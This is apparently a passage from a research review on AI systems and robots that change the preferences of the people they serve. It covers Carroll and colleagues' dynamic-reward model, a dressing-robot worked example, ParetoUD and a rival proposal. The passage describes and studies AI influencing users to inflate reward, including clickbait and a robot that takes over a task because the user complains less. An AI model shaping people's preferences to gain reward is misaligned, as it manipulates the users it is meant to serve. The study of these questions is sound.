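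Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model for such cases. Their dynamic-reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$ to the usual state of the world. $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action $a$ can change both:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

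Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. If one policy is best under every $R_\theta$ that could arise, it is the obvious choice. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which version of the person should judge the policies.

A robot that helps someone dress could face this problem. Suppose the person now values dressing alone at 1 and being dressed at −1. Once the robot has dressed them, they get used to it and value being dressed at 3, while dressing alone is still worth 1. Over ten mornings, the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare lead to different choices:

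| Objective | Which preferences judge | Dressing the person every day | Leaving them to dress alone | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has each morning | 26 | 10 | Dress them |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | 30 | 10 | Dress them |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | −10 | 10 | Leave them |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, counting today only | −1 | 1 | Leave them |

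One further objective uses the preferences the person would have had without the robot, and another rules out changing the person's preferences. Under either, the robot would leave the person alone here. A third requires the designer to specify the correct preferences in advance, which restates the problem.

None of these rules works everywhere. A robot that judges by initial preferences would keep dressing a person who started out used to it, even after they began to want independence. A rule that counts only today avoids rewarding slow influence but can still reward quick influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A longer horizon takes that lost trust into account, but it also increases the reward for slow influence. With real-time reward, dressing the person brings a net benefit only from the third morning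 onwards. LILI's long-term objective and its one-round variant differ in the same way.

The totals in the table also add values from before and after the change, which assumes a common scale. As the two-block example showed, choices cannot provide that scale. If the person's original feelings were three times as strong, they would still make the same choices, but dressing them would score 24 in real time and leaving them alone would score 30, so the robot would make the opposite decision. Even a designer who has settled on an objective may therefore be unable to apply it using behaviour alone.

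Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that could arise, and then picking one that no other such policy clearly beats. They call this ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". In the example, it rules out dressing the person, because their original self would object. They acknowledge that in many settings it would permit only inaction.

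Researchers on robot influence sometimes treat this model as equivalent to their own. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, for example, equates the changing reward function with a latent strategy. The two can be the same, but usually don't have to be. The drivers in that work who stopped yielding had changed their strategy, but they still wanted points for speed. None of the robot studies in the table measured whether a robot had changed what people wanted, so the danger is plausible but undocumented for these systems.

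### Whose preferences should count

If influence changes only a person's tactics or beliefs, we can judge it by their preferences, which stay the same. B prefers the near block both before and after the arm moves, so steering B away from it needs a justification B could accept, such as a fair division of the work.

Changed preferences are a harder case. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a personalised robot can end up manipulating its user. Designers may build in a goal such as compliance from the start, or the robot's model of the user may give too much weight to comfort or agreement, which gradually shapes how the robot behaves. The dressing robot could go wrong in the second way if it learned only that the person complains less once it has taken over.

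Kanwal and Tran reply to Carroll and colleagues that ParetoUD is too cautious, because machines that people use every day cannot avoid shaping their users. They propose allowing influence within limits. One limit restricts how much conflict a machine may create between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. Another requires that the person not regret what happened when they look back with the preferences they have at the end.

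Approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, since someone who has grown used to being dressed will probably approve of having been dressed. The final-reward objective has the same flaw. Kanwal and Tran therefore add limits on manipulation, but someone still has to decide how much manipulation to allow. Their model also treats preferences and beliefs as hidden variables that the machine must infer from behaviour, feedback and language, so it too has the problem of the two blocks. They present the model as a sketch and have not tested it with people.

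It would help to ask the person about the change beforehand. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers in such a model can fit very different situations. The person in the dressing example may be proud of managing alone and about to lose the habit, or embarrassed to accept help that would leave them more energy for things they enjoy. The values could be identical, but if the robot explained what was likely to happen, the first person would probably refuse and the second might agree. A robot that has both the person's consent beforehand and their approval afterwards has a much better case than one with only one of these.

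Consent given in advance should not bind people completely. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant might reasonably remind her of what she said. Likewise, before letting a tired patient stop, a rehabilitation robot could remind them of the goal they set last month.
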